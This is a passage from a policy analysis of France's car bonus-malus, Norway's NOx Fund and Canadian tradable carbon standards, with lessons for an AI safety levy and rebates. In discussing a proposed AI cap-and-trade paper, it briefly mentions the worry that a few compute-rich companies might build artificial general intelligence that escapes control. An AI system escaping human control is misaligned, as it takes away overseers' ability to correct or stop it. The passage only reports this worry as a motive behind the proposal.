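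The average emissions of new cars fell by about 16 grams per kilometre between 2003 and 2008. Changes in buyers' preferences account for 40% of that fall, the feebate's effect on prices for 14% and higher fuel prices for 13%. The remaining 33% comes from changes in the cars on offer and buyers' reactions to them. By 2008 the average buyer was willing to pay €568 more than in 2003–2005 for a car that emitted 10 grams less per kilometre. The increase ranged from €91 among younger, poorer rural buyers to €1,722 among older, richer urban buyers.

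Preferences changed in two steps. The first came in 2006–2007, after emissions labels became compulsory on new cars. The second was about twice as large and coincided with the feebate in 2008. If the feebate caused all of the second step, its full effect on new cars that year was nearly three times its effect through prices alone. The fee and rebate may have made people notice emissions or treat them as a matter of public concern.

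Timing is the only direct evidence for this explanation. Public concern about the environment was rising over the same period, so preferences could have changed without the feebate. Isis Durrmeyer, an economist on the team, later made this point and left the change in preferences out of her own evaluation.

### Who gained and who lost

Durrmeyer (2021), in *Winners and Losers*, combined car sales in 31,588 French municipalities with data on their residents to estimate how different kinds of household value price, size, power and fuel cost. She also modelled how carmakers set prices, then simulated 2008 without the feebate. She estimates that the payments alone cut the average emissions of new cars by 1.6%, close to the price effect in the companion study. The 3.9% in the 2011 study is larger partly because it also includes any change in preferences that the feebate caused.

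On these estimates, France gained €115–119 million a year. The scheme cost the state €210 million, or €23.90 per household. If households had paid for it through a tax, they would have been €39 million worse off as a group, while French carmakers' profits rose by €158 million. The national gain therefore came entirely from carmakers' profits. Most German carmakers lost business, as did some Asian and American ones, and judging by the arithmetic, the national total appears to leave out their losses. French companies specialised in the smaller cars that earned rebates, which helps explain the result.

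Which households gain depends on how the state covers the scheme's deficit. If everyone pays an equal tax, middle-income people gain most. If the tax is proportional to income, the scheme moves some money from the richest households to the poorest.

Durrmeyer also found that the feebate raised the average new car's emissions of nitrogen oxides by 0.5% and of fine particles by 0.3%. The feebate counted only CO2, so it favoured diesel cars, which emit less CO2 than comparable petrol cars but more of these two pollutants. The increase was largest in rich, densely populated places. The damage was small, at most €1.3 million a year for all local pollutants. An AI levy could have the same flaw if its safety score covered only some risks, because it would reward developers for reducing those even if other risks grew.

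### The 2026 evaluation

The scheme changed greatly after 2008. By 2022 the rebate, or bonus, went mainly to buyers of electric cars, and the fee, or malus, could reach €40,000. In *Le bonus-malus écologique* (June 2026), Conte, Dutronc-Postel and other economists at the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute, evaluated this later version. They matched registrations of new cars in 2022 and 2023 to the tax records of nearly 30 million households, and surveyed buyers about which car they would have chosen if their first choice had been unavailable.

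The researchers had to separate the effect of price from everything else that makes a car attractive. The bonus helped because poorer households received more than richer ones for the same car, so the two groups paid different prices for reasons unrelated to the car's quality. The researchers used this difference to estimate how buyers respond to price, then simulated the 2022 market without the bonus, without the malus, and without both.

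Without the bonus, households would have bought 17,700 fewer electric cars, a drop of 19%. The average emissions of new cars would have been 4.3% higher, and total sales 1.9% lower. The bonus therefore still increased total sales, but by far less than the 13.2% estimated for 2008. The malus had a smaller effect, lowering average emissions by 0.5% and mostly leading buyers to choose a slightly cleaner car of the same fuel type. Together, the bonus and malus cut average emissions by about 4.7%. An earlier IPP report, which Conte and colleagues cite, estimated the reduction in 2022 at about 12%, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

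About 81% of the people who bought electric cars would have bought them without the bonus, so it was very expensive for what it achieved.

| Estimated effect in 2022 | Bonus | Malus |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 avoided over the cars' lifetimes (tonnes) | 164,000 | 63,000 |
| Direct payments (€ million) | 502 paid out | 101 collected |
| Fuel and energy taxes lost (€ million) | 58 | 25 |
| Net result for the state (€ million) | −560 | +76 |
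| Gain or loss to buyers (€ million) | +63 | −19 |
| Overall result, valuing CO2 at €300 a tonne (€ million) | −448 | +76 |

The bonus cost the state about €3,400 per tonne of emissions avoided, more than ten times the €300 that French public bodies use as the value of avoiding a tonne. The bonus and malus together cost about €2,100 per tonne. The malus on its own reduced emissions while raising money. The state's cost includes lost fuel tax, since drivers pay less than one cent of tax per kilometre in an electric car and about seven in a petrol car.

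The overall results in the last row are less convincing, because the figures for buyers look too small. According to Conte and colleagues, about four fifths of the bonus money went to households that would have bought an electric car anyway, and these households gain the full bonus. Their gain alone should be about €400 million, well above the €63 million in the table. With that correction, the bonus's overall loss would be at most about €110 million. Buyers who paid €101 million in malus should likewise have lost at least that much, which would reduce the malus's overall gain to about zero. The malus would probably still do better than the bonus, but by a much smaller margin.

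The evaluation has some of the same gaps as the studies of 2008. It holds the range of cars and the manufacturers' prices fixed, so it can't measure how manufacturers redesign their cars in response. It also omits emissions from manufacturing, which decided the short-run result in the 2011 study.

Much of the bonus went to rich households, whose choices it changed least. The richest fifth buy about twice as many new cars as households in the middle. In the top 3% by income, 99% of those who bought electric cars would have done so without the bonus, compared with about 65% among households between the 11th and 30th percentiles. The malus also had less effect on the rich. Without it, buyers of taxed models in the poorest three tenths would have chosen cars emitting 3–4 grams more per kilometre, while the difference for those in the top 3% would have been only half a gram. On average, only the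 richest 1% of households paid more in malus than they received in bonus.

Aid restricted by income reached more of the people whose choices it could change. The French transport ministry's statistics service (SDES) reports in *En 2024, 67 % des aides de l'État à l'acquisition d'une voiture* (2026) that households below the median income received 67% of state aid for new electric cars in 2024. This was largely due to a subsidised leasing programme for low-income workers. Among buyers who received only the bonus, 82% had above-median incomes.

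### The present scheme

In 2026 the malus starts at 108 grams per kilometre, down from 113 in 2025 and 161 in 2008. It will start at 103 in 2027, when the maximum fee will reach €90,000. Since 2020 France has used a newer test that gives higher readings for the same car, so the rules have tightened since 2008 by more than the fall from 161 to 108 grams. The fee now rises with each gram. Under the schedule in force from March to December 2025, the buyer of a car that emitted 150 grams paid a fee of €3,119. Large families and some other buyers pay less.

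Since 2022 France has also imposed a malus on weight, which in 2026 applies to cars above 1,500 kilograms. It is partly meant to tax plug-in hybrids, which are heavy and can have very low official emissions even if their owners seldom charge them. Fully electric cars are exempt.

In December 2023, before ending the bonus, France restricted it to electric cars with low enough manufacturing emissions, which in practice excluded those made in Asia. Malgouyres, Mayer and Nolden note that the excluded models had made up about 30% of electric-car sales in 2023. The rule took account of manufacturing emissions, which the 2008 schedule had ignored. But it may also slow the move to electric cars, which usually make up for their higher manufacturing emissions after 30,000–50,000 kilometres.

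In July 2025 France replaced the bonus with aid through energy-saving certificates. Under this system, the state requires energy suppliers to bring about a certain amount of energy savings, and they can meet part of the requirement by helping households buy electric cars. Unlike the bonus, this aid isn't automatic, and the amount varies because the suppliers who pay it have some freedom to set it.

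Car buyers still face something like a feebate, with a fee on high-emitting cars and help towards electric ones, but the two are no longer part of one scheme. The malus is an ordinary tax, which the government expects to raise about €1 billion in 2026, and the aid comes from energy companies. Nothing in the design now makes the revenue from the malus match the amount of aid.

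## The case for refunds by spending: Norway's NOx Fund

Norway also charges companies for nitrogen oxides, but most of the money goes to a fund, run by business organisations, that helps its members pay for cleaner equipment. The fund doesn't need a common measure of output, which would be hard to find for ships, oil platforms, fishing boats and factories. It also lets a low fee have the effect of a much higher tax. Emissions have fallen substantially since the fund began, although some projects it paid for would probably have gone ahead anyway.

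### The bargain

Norway's parliament introduced a NOx tax in 2007. It covers propulsion engines above 750 kilowatts; other engines, boilers and turbines above 10 megawatts; and gas flares. Under pressure from the industries affected, parliament exempted firms that joined an agreement with the state to reduce emissions. In 2008, 14 business organisations signed the first agreement and set up the NOx Fund. Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues (2024) evaluated the arrangement for the environment ministry in *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOx*.

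Members of the agreement pay the fund for each kilogram of NOx they emit, at a lower rate than the tax. At first the tax was 15.39 Norwegian kroner per kilogram, while the fund charged oil and gas companies 11 kroner and everyone else 4. By 2023 the tax was 24.46 kroner and the fund's two rates were 17 and 11. The tax rose to 26.94 kroner in 2026.

Members can apply for support for measures that reduce NOx. The fund pays up to 70% of the cost, capped at 500 kroner for each kilogram cut per year. It pays afterwards, based on documented reductions, and the consultancy DNV verifies the finished work. Nearly all eligible applicants receive support.

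By the end of 2024, 944 firms had joined the fund, according to the finance ministry's consultation paper *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026). They pay it about 1 billion kroner a year. The state expects only about 45 million kroner from the tax in 2026 and estimated that the exemption would cost it 1.7 billion in 2025. The fund has five or six employees and costs about 20 million kroner a year to run, roughly 2% of what it collects.

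### The ceilings and the collective penalty

The first two agreements required members to carry out measures that would reduce emissions by a set amount, assuming normal activity. For example, a ship that uses 100 megawatt-hours of energy a year and emits 5 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour emits 500 kilograms a year. If new equipment halved its emissions per kilowatt-hour, the fund would record a cut of 250 kilograms, even if the ship then sailed twice as much and still emitted 500 kilograms. Since 2018 the agreement has instead limited members' total emissions over each two-year period.

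| Period | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Measures cutting 18,000 tonnes a year |
| 2011–2017 | Measures cutting 16,000 tonnes a year |
| 2018–2019 | At most 202,510 tonnes over two years |
| 2020–2021 | At most 192,510 tonnes |
| 2022–2023 | At most 182,510 tonnes |
| 2024–2025 | At most 172,510 tonnes |
| 2026–2027 | At most 161,000 tonnes |

If members exceed a ceiling by more than 3%, they can all become liable for tax on their emissions over the two years. The rate is the ordinary tax rate multiplied by 15 times the overshoot. With a 4% overshoot, members would pay 60% of the ordinary rate, or about 16 kroner per kilogram at the 2026 rate. For 2026–2027, the tax would total about 2.7 billion kroner, on top of what members had already paid the fund. The state had never imposed this penalty as of Grieg and colleagues' evaluation.

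The penalty gives the fund a strong reason to raise its fee or its support when emissions are too high. It probably has little direct effect on individual firms, since each produces only a small part of total emissions. Some firms told Grieg and colleagues about the fund's advice and support but seemed hardly aware of the collective limit.

### How much emissions fell

Annual emissions from firms liable for the tax, nearly all of them members, fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Grieg and colleagues multiplied each sector's inflation-adjusted revenue by its 2007 emissions per krone, and assumed this intensity would have fallen by 1% a year. Actual emissions were an average of 45,000 tonnes a year lower than this estimate.

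That is probably too high an estimate of the fund's effect, because it includes the effects of other policies, such as international emission rules for new ships. The fund's own verified projects cut emissions by about 30,000 tonnes a year, and some of those cuts were outside Norway because the ships sail elsewhere. More accurate reporting also explains part of the recorded fall. Shipping reduced its emissions the most, while oil and gas emissions stayed close to the level expected without the policy.

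Norway still missed its main international target. It had promised to keep its total emissions to 156,000 tonnes a year or less from 2010, but emitted about 202,000 that year and didn't reach the target until 2014. It met its 2020 target three years early.

Between 2018 and 2024 the fund paid 4.97 billion kroner toward 441 completed measures, which it estimates cut emissions by about 17,400 tonnes a year. That is 285 kroner per kilogram of annual reduction, or about 29 kroner per kilogram if the equipment lasts ten years. The full cost is higher because firms pay part of it themselves. Grieg and colleagues, also assuming a ten-year lifetime, put the average investment cost at about 100 kroner per kilogram in 2022. Costs have tended to rise over time, which suggests that firms made the cheaper cuts first.

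### Why a low fee can be enough

A member has two reasons to invest in cutting emissions: it pays less to the fund afterwards, and the fund covers part of the cost. If the fee is f per kilogram and the fund pays a share s of the cost, a firm gains from any measure that costs less than f/(1 − s) per kilogram. With a fee of 10 kroner and 75% support, a firm breaks even on a measure costing 40 kroner per kilogram, because it pays 10 kroner itself and saves 10 kroner in fees. A plain tax would have to be 40 kroner per kilogram to have the same effect.

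The schemes add different amounts to the cost of production. The table compares three charges that make the same equipment worth buying, for a firm with average emissions.

| Scheme | Charge (kroner per kg) | Costliest measure worth taking (kroner per kg) | Net charge on remaining emissions (kroner per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tax | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Refund by output | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Refund of 75% of spending | 10 | 40 | 10 |

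Refunding by spending, like refunding by output, leaves production cheaper than a tax does, so matching the tax's total cut in emissions takes more expensive equipment. This requires a charge above 40 kroner under refunding by output, while the charge under refunding by spending also has to rise but stays below the tax. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020) prove this ranking for an industry of many small firms in *Refunding Emission Payments*. They conclude that both refunds cost more than an ideal tax because they rely too much on equipment and too little on lower output.

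Which refund comes closer to the tax depends on the industry. If emissions rise almost in proportion to output, refunding by output removes nearly all the incentive to produce less, so refunding by spending does better. Refunding by output can do better when, for example, each extra unit a firm produces takes more of a polluting input than the last. In this model, for the same total cut in emissions, the refund that leaves firms with higher combined profits is also better for society.

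Firms that already have low emissions tend to prefer refunds by output, while high emitters tend to prefer refunds by spending, especially if they are about to replace old equipment and can get a large subsidy for it.

In 2014 Hagem, Sterner and Bjart Holtsmark applied the comparison to Norway. According to Grieg and colleagues, the three calculated that a plain tax would have to be four times the fund's fee to cut emissions as much if support covered 75% of costs, and five times if it covered 80%. Before 2018 the tax was four to five times the fee for firms outside oil and gas, and Grieg and colleagues put the usual maximum support at 75–80%, so the fund and the full tax gave those firms about the same incentive to buy equipment. Since 2019 the tax has been only a little over twice the lower fee, so the fund has given the stronger incentive.

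The size of the subsidy matters a lot. France's NOx tax funded subsidies that covered only 15% of the cost of ordinary measures and 30% of the cost of innovative ones. By the same formula, a 15% subsidy makes a charge only about 18% stronger.

A fund can also reward emissions reductions instead of spending. Heimvik and Amundsen prefer this refund rule where no tax or quota is possible. They show that either of the rules they compare can keep NOx falling along a planned path, and that one of them can match the result of an optimal tax without refunds. Norway's scheme also partly rewards reductions, because it caps support at 500 kroner per kilogram of NOx cut, so the most expensive projects receive support in proportion to their reductions.

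Refunding by spending also avoids the Swedish scheme's incentive to keep know-how secret. A Norwegian firm loses nothing when another member cuts its emissions, and the cut helps all members stay under the ceiling. The fund spreads information about new equipment. The shipping company Ulvan told Grieg and colleagues that the fund had brought forward new boat technology by ten years, though firms that receive subsidies from the fund have reason to praise it.

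### Paying for projects that would have happened anyway

The finance ministry points out that a project may receive support without needing it. Firms replace engines for many reasons, and a new engine often saves fuel as well as reducing NOx. Firms interviewed by Grieg and colleagues said the support had been decisive for many investments. Equinor, the state-controlled oil company, said its offshore wind farm Hywind Tampen would probably not have been possible without it. Because these firms received the subsidies themselves, their accounts may be biased.

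Judging by their costs, many projects seem to have had other benefits. An average cost of 100 kroner per kilogram over ten years works out to an investment of 1,000 kroner for each kilogram cut per year. The fund pays at most 500 kroner of this, and lower payments to the fund would save the firm another 110–170 kroner over the ten years at 2023 rates. The remaining 330–390 kroner must come from something else, such as lower fuel bills and carbon taxes, or equipment that lasts much longer than ten years. A few very expensive projects may also have raised the average. Firms may still have needed the support to go ahead, but the fund shouldn't get credit for every kilogram its projects cut.

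A fund can delay investment. In 2007 firms were paying the tax but knew an agreement would follow in 2008, so they had a reason to wait for the subsidy.

### Padded costs and industry control

A firm knows more about its costs than the fund does, and it gains by exaggerating them. At 70% support, a firm that inflates its bill by 43% recovers its full true cost. It can also include ordinary maintenance in the application, or choose the technology whose price is hardest to check. DNV's review of applications and the limit per kilogram make this harder. Grieg and colleagues evaluated the agreements, not the fund's own practices, so their report doesn't establish how much firms have padded their applications.

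The fund's members are business organisations, and its board sets the fees. The participant agreement (NOX Fund, 2017) allows the fund to charge some industries more if their organisation agrees. In 2022 oil and gas companies paid in 596 million kroner and received less than 2 million, so they were mostly paying for other industries' equipment. The state bore much of this cost because it taxes oil profits at 78%. Grieg and colleagues estimate that the transfer cost the state 376 million kroner that year.

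Without limits, a board of this kind would have good reason to keep fees low and demand little in return. The ceiling and the threat of the tax limit its freedom, but both depend on honest emission figures. The tax authority doesn't check what members report because errors cost the state no revenue, and the fund does much of the quality control. Grieg and colleagues argue that members have little reason to under-report, since they would then finance larger cuts than necessary. That seems backwards, because a firm that reports lower emissions pays less and makes the ceiling easier to meet. The environment agency's check every two years is therefore an important safeguard.

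The evaluation also casts doubt on whether industry needed the exemption. Grieg and colleagues estimate that the full tax would have turned a profit into a loss in only 3% of the yearly company results they examined. It would have lowered operating profits by about 6% in shipping and 0.1% in oil and gas. These estimates assume that firms would have produced and invested as before. The evaluation found that the current agreement cuts emissions the most, but that a plain tax would cut them at lower cost and would be the best alternative.

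The agreement runs to the end of 2027. In April 2026 the finance ministry asked whether to end the tax in 2028 or 2030, because Norway's emissions in 2024 were 43% below their 2005 level, well beyond the 23% cut it had promised. Ending the tax would remove the basis for the fund. Norsk Industri, the federation of Norwegian industries, asked the government to keep both until 2030 so that firms could finish planned projects (*Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften*, 2026). Offshore Norge (2026), which represents the oil industry, also preferred 2030. It is unusual for an industry to ask to keep a pollution tax for longer, and the subsidies are the likely reason.

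### What a fund for AI safeguards would have to verify

An AI fund could collect a fee from developers and pay part of the cost of approved safeguards. An inspector would need to check that a safeguard was in place and covered the right models. This is much easier than scoring each developer's overall safety, and the fund would not have to rank developers. Hagem and colleagues note that some technologies are easy to check by inspection, while others are too complex or subtle. Secure storage for model weights would probably be fairly easy to check, but a training method meant to make a model more honest would not.

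Installing a safeguard doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep using it. About 41% of the emission cuts from the Norwegian fund's projects came wholly or partly from catalytic cleaning, which costs money to run. Grieg and colleagues expect firms to stop using this equipment if the charge ends. Another 12% came from switching to liquefied natural gas. Many of those engines can also burn ordinary fuel, and many firms switched back when gas prices rose during the war in Ukraine. An AI developer could similarly loosen a misuse filter after inspection if the filter annoyed customers, so an AI fund would need to repeat its checks.

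Even a safeguard in constant use might do little to reduce risk. Norwegian engineers can estimate how many kilograms of NOx a catalyst removes, which lets the fund limit what it pays per kilogram. Nobody can yet say how much risk a misuse filter removes, so an AI fund would have to base payments mainly on cost. Developers could then claim ordinary product testing as safety work, and the fund could not check the bill against an estimate of the risk reduced.

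## The case for tradable performance standards

Norway's fund has to decide which equipment to fund. Under a tradable performance standard, the regulator only sets a required average emission intensity, and firms trade credits to meet it. Each firm's payment follows the feebate formula, but the market sets the price. Tradable standards worked well for removing lead from American petrol. In Alberta, which produces more than half of Canada's emissions from large industry, credits piled up until they sold for less than a quarter of the official price.

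### From a standard to a payment

Most of Canada's carbon pricing for industry works this way. Rivers (2026), in *One Federation, Many Prices*, counts 748 industrial plants that each emit at least 50,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and together emit about 40% of the national total. A plant's limit is its output multiplied by a standard. In Ontario the standard for gold is 7.21 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per kilogram, so a mine that produces 1,000 kilograms may emit 7,210 tonnes. If it emits 6,210 tonnes, it earns 1,000 credits. If it emits 8,210 tonnes, it has to buy 1,000 credits from other firms or from the regulator, which sells them at a fixed "headline" price. Credits therefore seldom cost more than the headline price.

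Let a firm produce q units at intensity e, under a standard of s. It emits e × q and may emit s × q, so at a credit price of p it owes

net payment = p × q × (e − s)

This is the feebate formula with s as a fixed pivot. If the three Swedish plants from the first section faced a standard of 200 kilograms of NOx per GWh and credits traded at 50 kronor, plant A would emit 5,000 kilograms less than its limit and sell 5,000 credits to plant B, which would need that many. B would pay A 250,000 kronor and plant C would pay nothing, as under the refunded charge.

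### Fixing the average instead of the price

The two schemes diverge once plant B cuts its emissions to 200 kilograms per GWh. Under the refunded charge, the average falls to 187.5 and a kilogram still costs 50 kronor. Under the standard, plant A has 5,000 credits and no buyer. Unless firms expect to need credits later, their price drops to zero and no plant gains by cutting further. A feebate fixes the price and lets the average vary, while a tradable standard does the reverse. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, similarly argues that cheaper car technology would cause the price of fuel-economy credits to plummet, but a feebate would keep rewarding improvement.

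A fixed average is still attractive if the regulator knows what average it wants and the unit is easy to measure. In the 1980s the United States required refineries to cut the lead in petrol to a tenth of its original level, and from 1982 it let them trade credits. They had met the target by the time the programme ended in 1987. *Price Limits in a Tradable Performance Standard* (Wang, Pizer and Munnings, 2021) cites the programme as a highly cost-effective success.

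They nevertheless argue that a feebate would usually be cheaper for carbon. A standard forces firms to meet the same average even when cutting emissions is expensive. With a fixed fee, firms cut less when cuts are expensive and more when they are cheap, so they reach the same average over time at a lower cost. This is an advantage as long as an extra tonne does about the same damage whatever the total, which is roughly true of CO2 over a few years. If damage rises steeply with emissions, the standard's fixed average can be better.

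With constant damage per tonne, the share of the cost that a feebate saves is v²/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the credit price divided by its average. If the standard deviation is half the average, the saving is 20%. Wang and colleagues applied this formula to two schemes as they stood in about 2020. California's low-carbon fuel standard, which began in 2011, gives credits to suppliers of cleaner fuels and makes oil refiners buy them. Credit prices had ranged from about $20 to $140 a ton, and the estimated saving was 18% at a typical price of $70. China's national market was starting with more than 2,000 coal-fired generators, each with permits equal to its output times a benchmark. The estimated saving there was 59%, but it ranges from 39% to 83% depending on the expected price, and it rests on a cost curve fitted to four points from two models.

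### Alberta's surplus of credits

Alberta's carbon market shows how a falling credit price weakens the incentive to cut emissions. Credits there sold for less than C$20 a tonne at the end of 2025, against a headline price of C$95, according to the Canadian Climate Institute's *How to fix Alberta's broken carbon market*. A firm that can buy a credit for C$20 has little reason to spend C$50 on avoiding a tonne of emissions.

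In November 2025 the federal and Alberta governments signed a memorandum promising higher carbon prices. S&P Global's *Strong carbon price momentum in Alberta slows as market awaits policy clarity* (2026) reports that credits had risen by 106% by late January. They were at about C$40 in May and C$35 in June, and fell further in August. Anyone planning a carbon-capture plant that will run for decades has to guess how political decisions will affect this price.

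The surplus kept growing in 2025, as Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026) sets out.

| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions covered by the scheme | 164.7 | 152.1 |
| Emissions above the limits, which firms had to cover | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| New credits requested by firms below their limits | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Firms used credits to cover 12.7 million tonnes of their 2025 excess emissions. They and other holders have about 60 million credits banked, including some that the province has yet to issue. If firms kept using credits at the 2025 rate, these would last nearly five years even if nobody earned more.

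Alberta tightens most of its standards by 2% a year, but firms' emission intensity has been falling faster, largely because gas and renewables have replaced coal in power generation. Another cause was that small oil and gas sites could choose whether to join the scheme. Joining spared them the federal fuel charge. When Canada abolished that charge in April 2025, operators withdrew many of the sites that owed credits and regrouped the rest to earn as many credits as possible. The withdrawn sites still emit, but their withdrawal accounts for most of the fall in covered emissions. An AI scheme that developers could join or leave at will, or enter with only their safest models, would have the same weakness.

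In late 2025 Alberta also created "investment credits". The number of credits a firm receives is its spending on an approved project divided by the headline price. The law firm Blakes notes criticism that these credits don't depend on verified emission cuts and could add to the surplus. They reintroduce the problem with Norway's fund, that spending is a poor substitute for results.

The two governments agreed on a fix in May 2026. The headline price will rise from C$95 to C$140 by 2040, according to EY (2026). Alberta will also ban transfers of credits below a minimum price, except for older credits. The minimum will be C$60 in 2030 and rise to C$110 in 2040, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also announced joint contracts for difference covering 75 million tonnes of reductions. In these contracts, the government guarantees a project a set price for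 its credits and pays the difference if the market price is lower.

Nicholas Rivers and Andrew Leach, writing in Policy Options (2026), think firms will get around the minimum price. A seller could charge C$60 for a credit and sell the buyer something else at a discount, or a big emitter could buy a clean plant outright, along with its credits. Alberta could also loosen the standards for everyone, which would not show up in any transaction. They propose that the province instead offer to buy any number of credits at the minimum price. Nobody would then sell for less, and the province would have to pay for any surplus it created.

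That discipline could be expensive. Buying every credit now in the bank at C$60 would cost about C$3.6 billion, although Alberta could exclude old credits. In *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers*, Brezden (2026) reports that the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, has a similar worry about the contracts for difference.

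### How a cleaner average can mean more pollution

Even with a stable price, a standard limits only the average emission rate. Producers can meet it by selling less of their dirty fuel, more clean fuel, or both. In the formula, each unit of fuel costs its producer p × (e − s), so producers cleaner than the standard receive a subsidy even though they still pollute, as they do under Sweden's refund. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, show that total emissions can rise as a result.

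Suppose that dirty fuel emits 100 kilograms per unit and clean fuel 60, and the regulator sets a standard of 84.

| | Dirty fuel (units) | Clean fuel (units) | Average (kg per unit) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 80 | 20 | 92 | 9,200 |
| Producers mainly replace dirty fuel | 60 | 40 | 84 | 8,400 |
| Producers mainly add clean fuel | 75 | 50 | 84 | 10,500 |

The outcome in the last row is possible if sales of clean fuel respond much more strongly to price than sales of dirty fuel. It is more likely under a lax standard, because a standard close to the dirty fuel's intensity puts a small tax on dirty fuel and gives a large subsidy to clean fuel.

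Holland and colleagues then simulated a national standard for petrol and ethanol in the United States and found that it was unlikely to raise emissions. Under one set of assumptions, a 10% cut in intensity lowered emissions by 45%. The larger problem was the cost of that 10% cut, which was $307 to $2,272 per ton of CO2 avoided, counting losses to producers and consumers. The cheapest policy with the same effect on emissions cost $60 to $868 per ton. Under that policy, the regulator divides emissions by past fuel production instead of current production, so selling more clean fuel no longer helps firms meet the standard, which becomes, in effect, a cap on total emissions.

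Another remedy keeps the standard but adds a tax on all fuel. Suppose the credit price equals the damage per kilogram, t, and the tax per unit of fuel is t × s, where s is the standard. A producer emitting e kilograms per unit then pays t × (e − s) + t × s, which equals t × e, so the subsidy disappears. The equivalent for AI would be a flat charge on use alongside credit trading.

Alberta's oil sands offer a small example of the subsidy. *Alberta Carbon Price Barely Raises Oil Sands Costs, Study Finds* reports an analysis by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, of how the scheme changed the cost of producing one more barrel in 2023. The effect ranged from an extra C$4.05 to a saving of C$1.09, so carbon pricing made it cheaper for some projects to produce more oil.

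Supporters reply, as they do for Sweden's refund, that the standard protects firms from competitors who pay no charge. At C$95 a tonne, the gold mine that emitted 8,210 tonnes would pay C$95,000 for its credits, compared with C$780,000 under a plain tax. Either way, it would save C$95 for each tonne it avoided. Such protection is easier to justify for gold or steel than for electricity, which has much less foreign competition. AI is probably closer to steel, since customers can switch to a model from another country within days.

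### A proposal to trade AI computation

*AI Cap-and-Trade* applies this kind of trading to AI, but its permits cover electricity rather than safeguards. Each year a public body would give every large AI company free electricity allowances for running its models. A company's allowances would equal its number of calculations, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per calculation and by a factor that the body could adjust for individual companies. A company that used less electricity per calculation than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances or save them. Training would be exempt because, according to the proposal, limiting it would harm research too much.

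The aims are to reduce emissions and to give small, efficient companies something to sell. Safety comes in only indirectly, through the worry that a few companies with most of the computing power might be the first to build artificial general intelligence and escape control. Efficiency is also much easier to trade than safety because a meter can record it. As the paper puts it, "one cannot incentivize what one cannot measure". In its one suggestion aimed at safe models, which doesn't involve trading, a developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period.

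The allowances are free to prevent "AI leakage", meaning that companies move abroad to avoid the cost. But because they grow with a company's calculations, the scheme is really a tradable performance standard and caps nothing. This undermines the paper's main theorem, that companies would run fewer calculations. The proof holds each company's allowance fixed. A calculation then costs a to run plus b, the price of the permit it uses up. Under the proposed rule, however, the calculation also earns new permits, worth b × B/E, where B is the benchmark and E is the company's own power use per calculation (leaving out the adjustment factor). The full cost is

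a + b × (1 − B/E)

For a company more efficient than the benchmark, B/E is greater than 1, so a calculation costs it less than it would with no scheme. The company would therefore run more calculations, just as the standard leads producers to sell more clean fuel. Basing allowances on a two-year average, as the EU does for carbon, would delay this effect but not remove it.

### What a safety credit would need

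A market in AI safety would first need a common unit. One developer might earn credits for filters that block questions about biological weapons and sell them to another whose model files are easy to steal, but nobody knows how to weigh one risk against the other. Scoring errors also do more harm here than in a feebate. If a regulator overrates a developer under a feebate, the developer receives too much money, but every other developer still faces the same charge for a lower score. Under a tradable standard, the overrated developer can sell its undeserved credits, and the buyer can then skip a safeguard it would otherwise have needed.

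A tradable standard would also need many traders, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A developer could refuse to sell credits to a rival. *Tradable Fuel Economy Credits* (Rubin, Leiby and Greene, 2009) found that market power among car makers reduced the savings from trading only modestly, but an AI credit market would have far fewer traders.

Finally, someone would have to buy credits when nobody else wanted them. If a cheap new safety technique brought every developer up to the standard at once, credits would become worthless just when further progress had become affordable. A government could make a standing offer to buy them, as Rivers and Leach propose for Alberta. Wang and colleagues describe an alternative that uses no public money. All firms hand their permits to an auction with a minimum price, buy back what they need, and share the proceeds according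 to how many permits each contributed.

In the Swedish example after plant B's improvement, the three plants would hand in 80,000 permits and buy back 75,000. At a minimum price of 50 kronor, A would receive a net 187,500 kronor, while B would pay 62,500 and C 125,000. These are the same payments as under Sweden's refunded charge. Whenever the price is at its floor, the tradable standard becomes a feebate whose pivot point is the actual average. If regulators expected AI safety credits to trade mostly at the floor price, setting up a feebate from the start would be simpler.

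## The case for an AI risk levy with safeguard rebates

The main argument for an AI feebate is that developers keep most of the profit from powerful models while other people bear much of the risk. Lawyers and economists have proposed taxes, credits and insurance fees to correct this, but none of them appears to have published a detailed feebate for AI safety. The case for one therefore has to draw on these related proposals and on experience with feebates and refunded emission charges in Sweden, France and Norway.

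### Why charge developers in advance

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, call the mismatch between private rewards and shared harms the "social misalignment problem", according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), the published version of their article, reports that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. We would expect such a ratio if labs bore only part of the risk, though it doesn't prove on its own that they spend too little on safety.

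Courts can make a company pay for harm after it occurs, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that after an existential catastrophe, few if any parties could be held accountable. A levy avoids this problem because developers pay before any disaster.

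The refund makes such a levy much cheaper for the industry. Suppose the rate is 0.1% of revenue for each point of a risk score, and the revenue-weighted average score is 40. A developer with revenue of $20 billion and a score of 50 would owe $1 billion under a plain tax, but only $200 million after the refund. Either way, it would save about $20 million for each point it cut from its score, though less with the refund if there were only a few developers.

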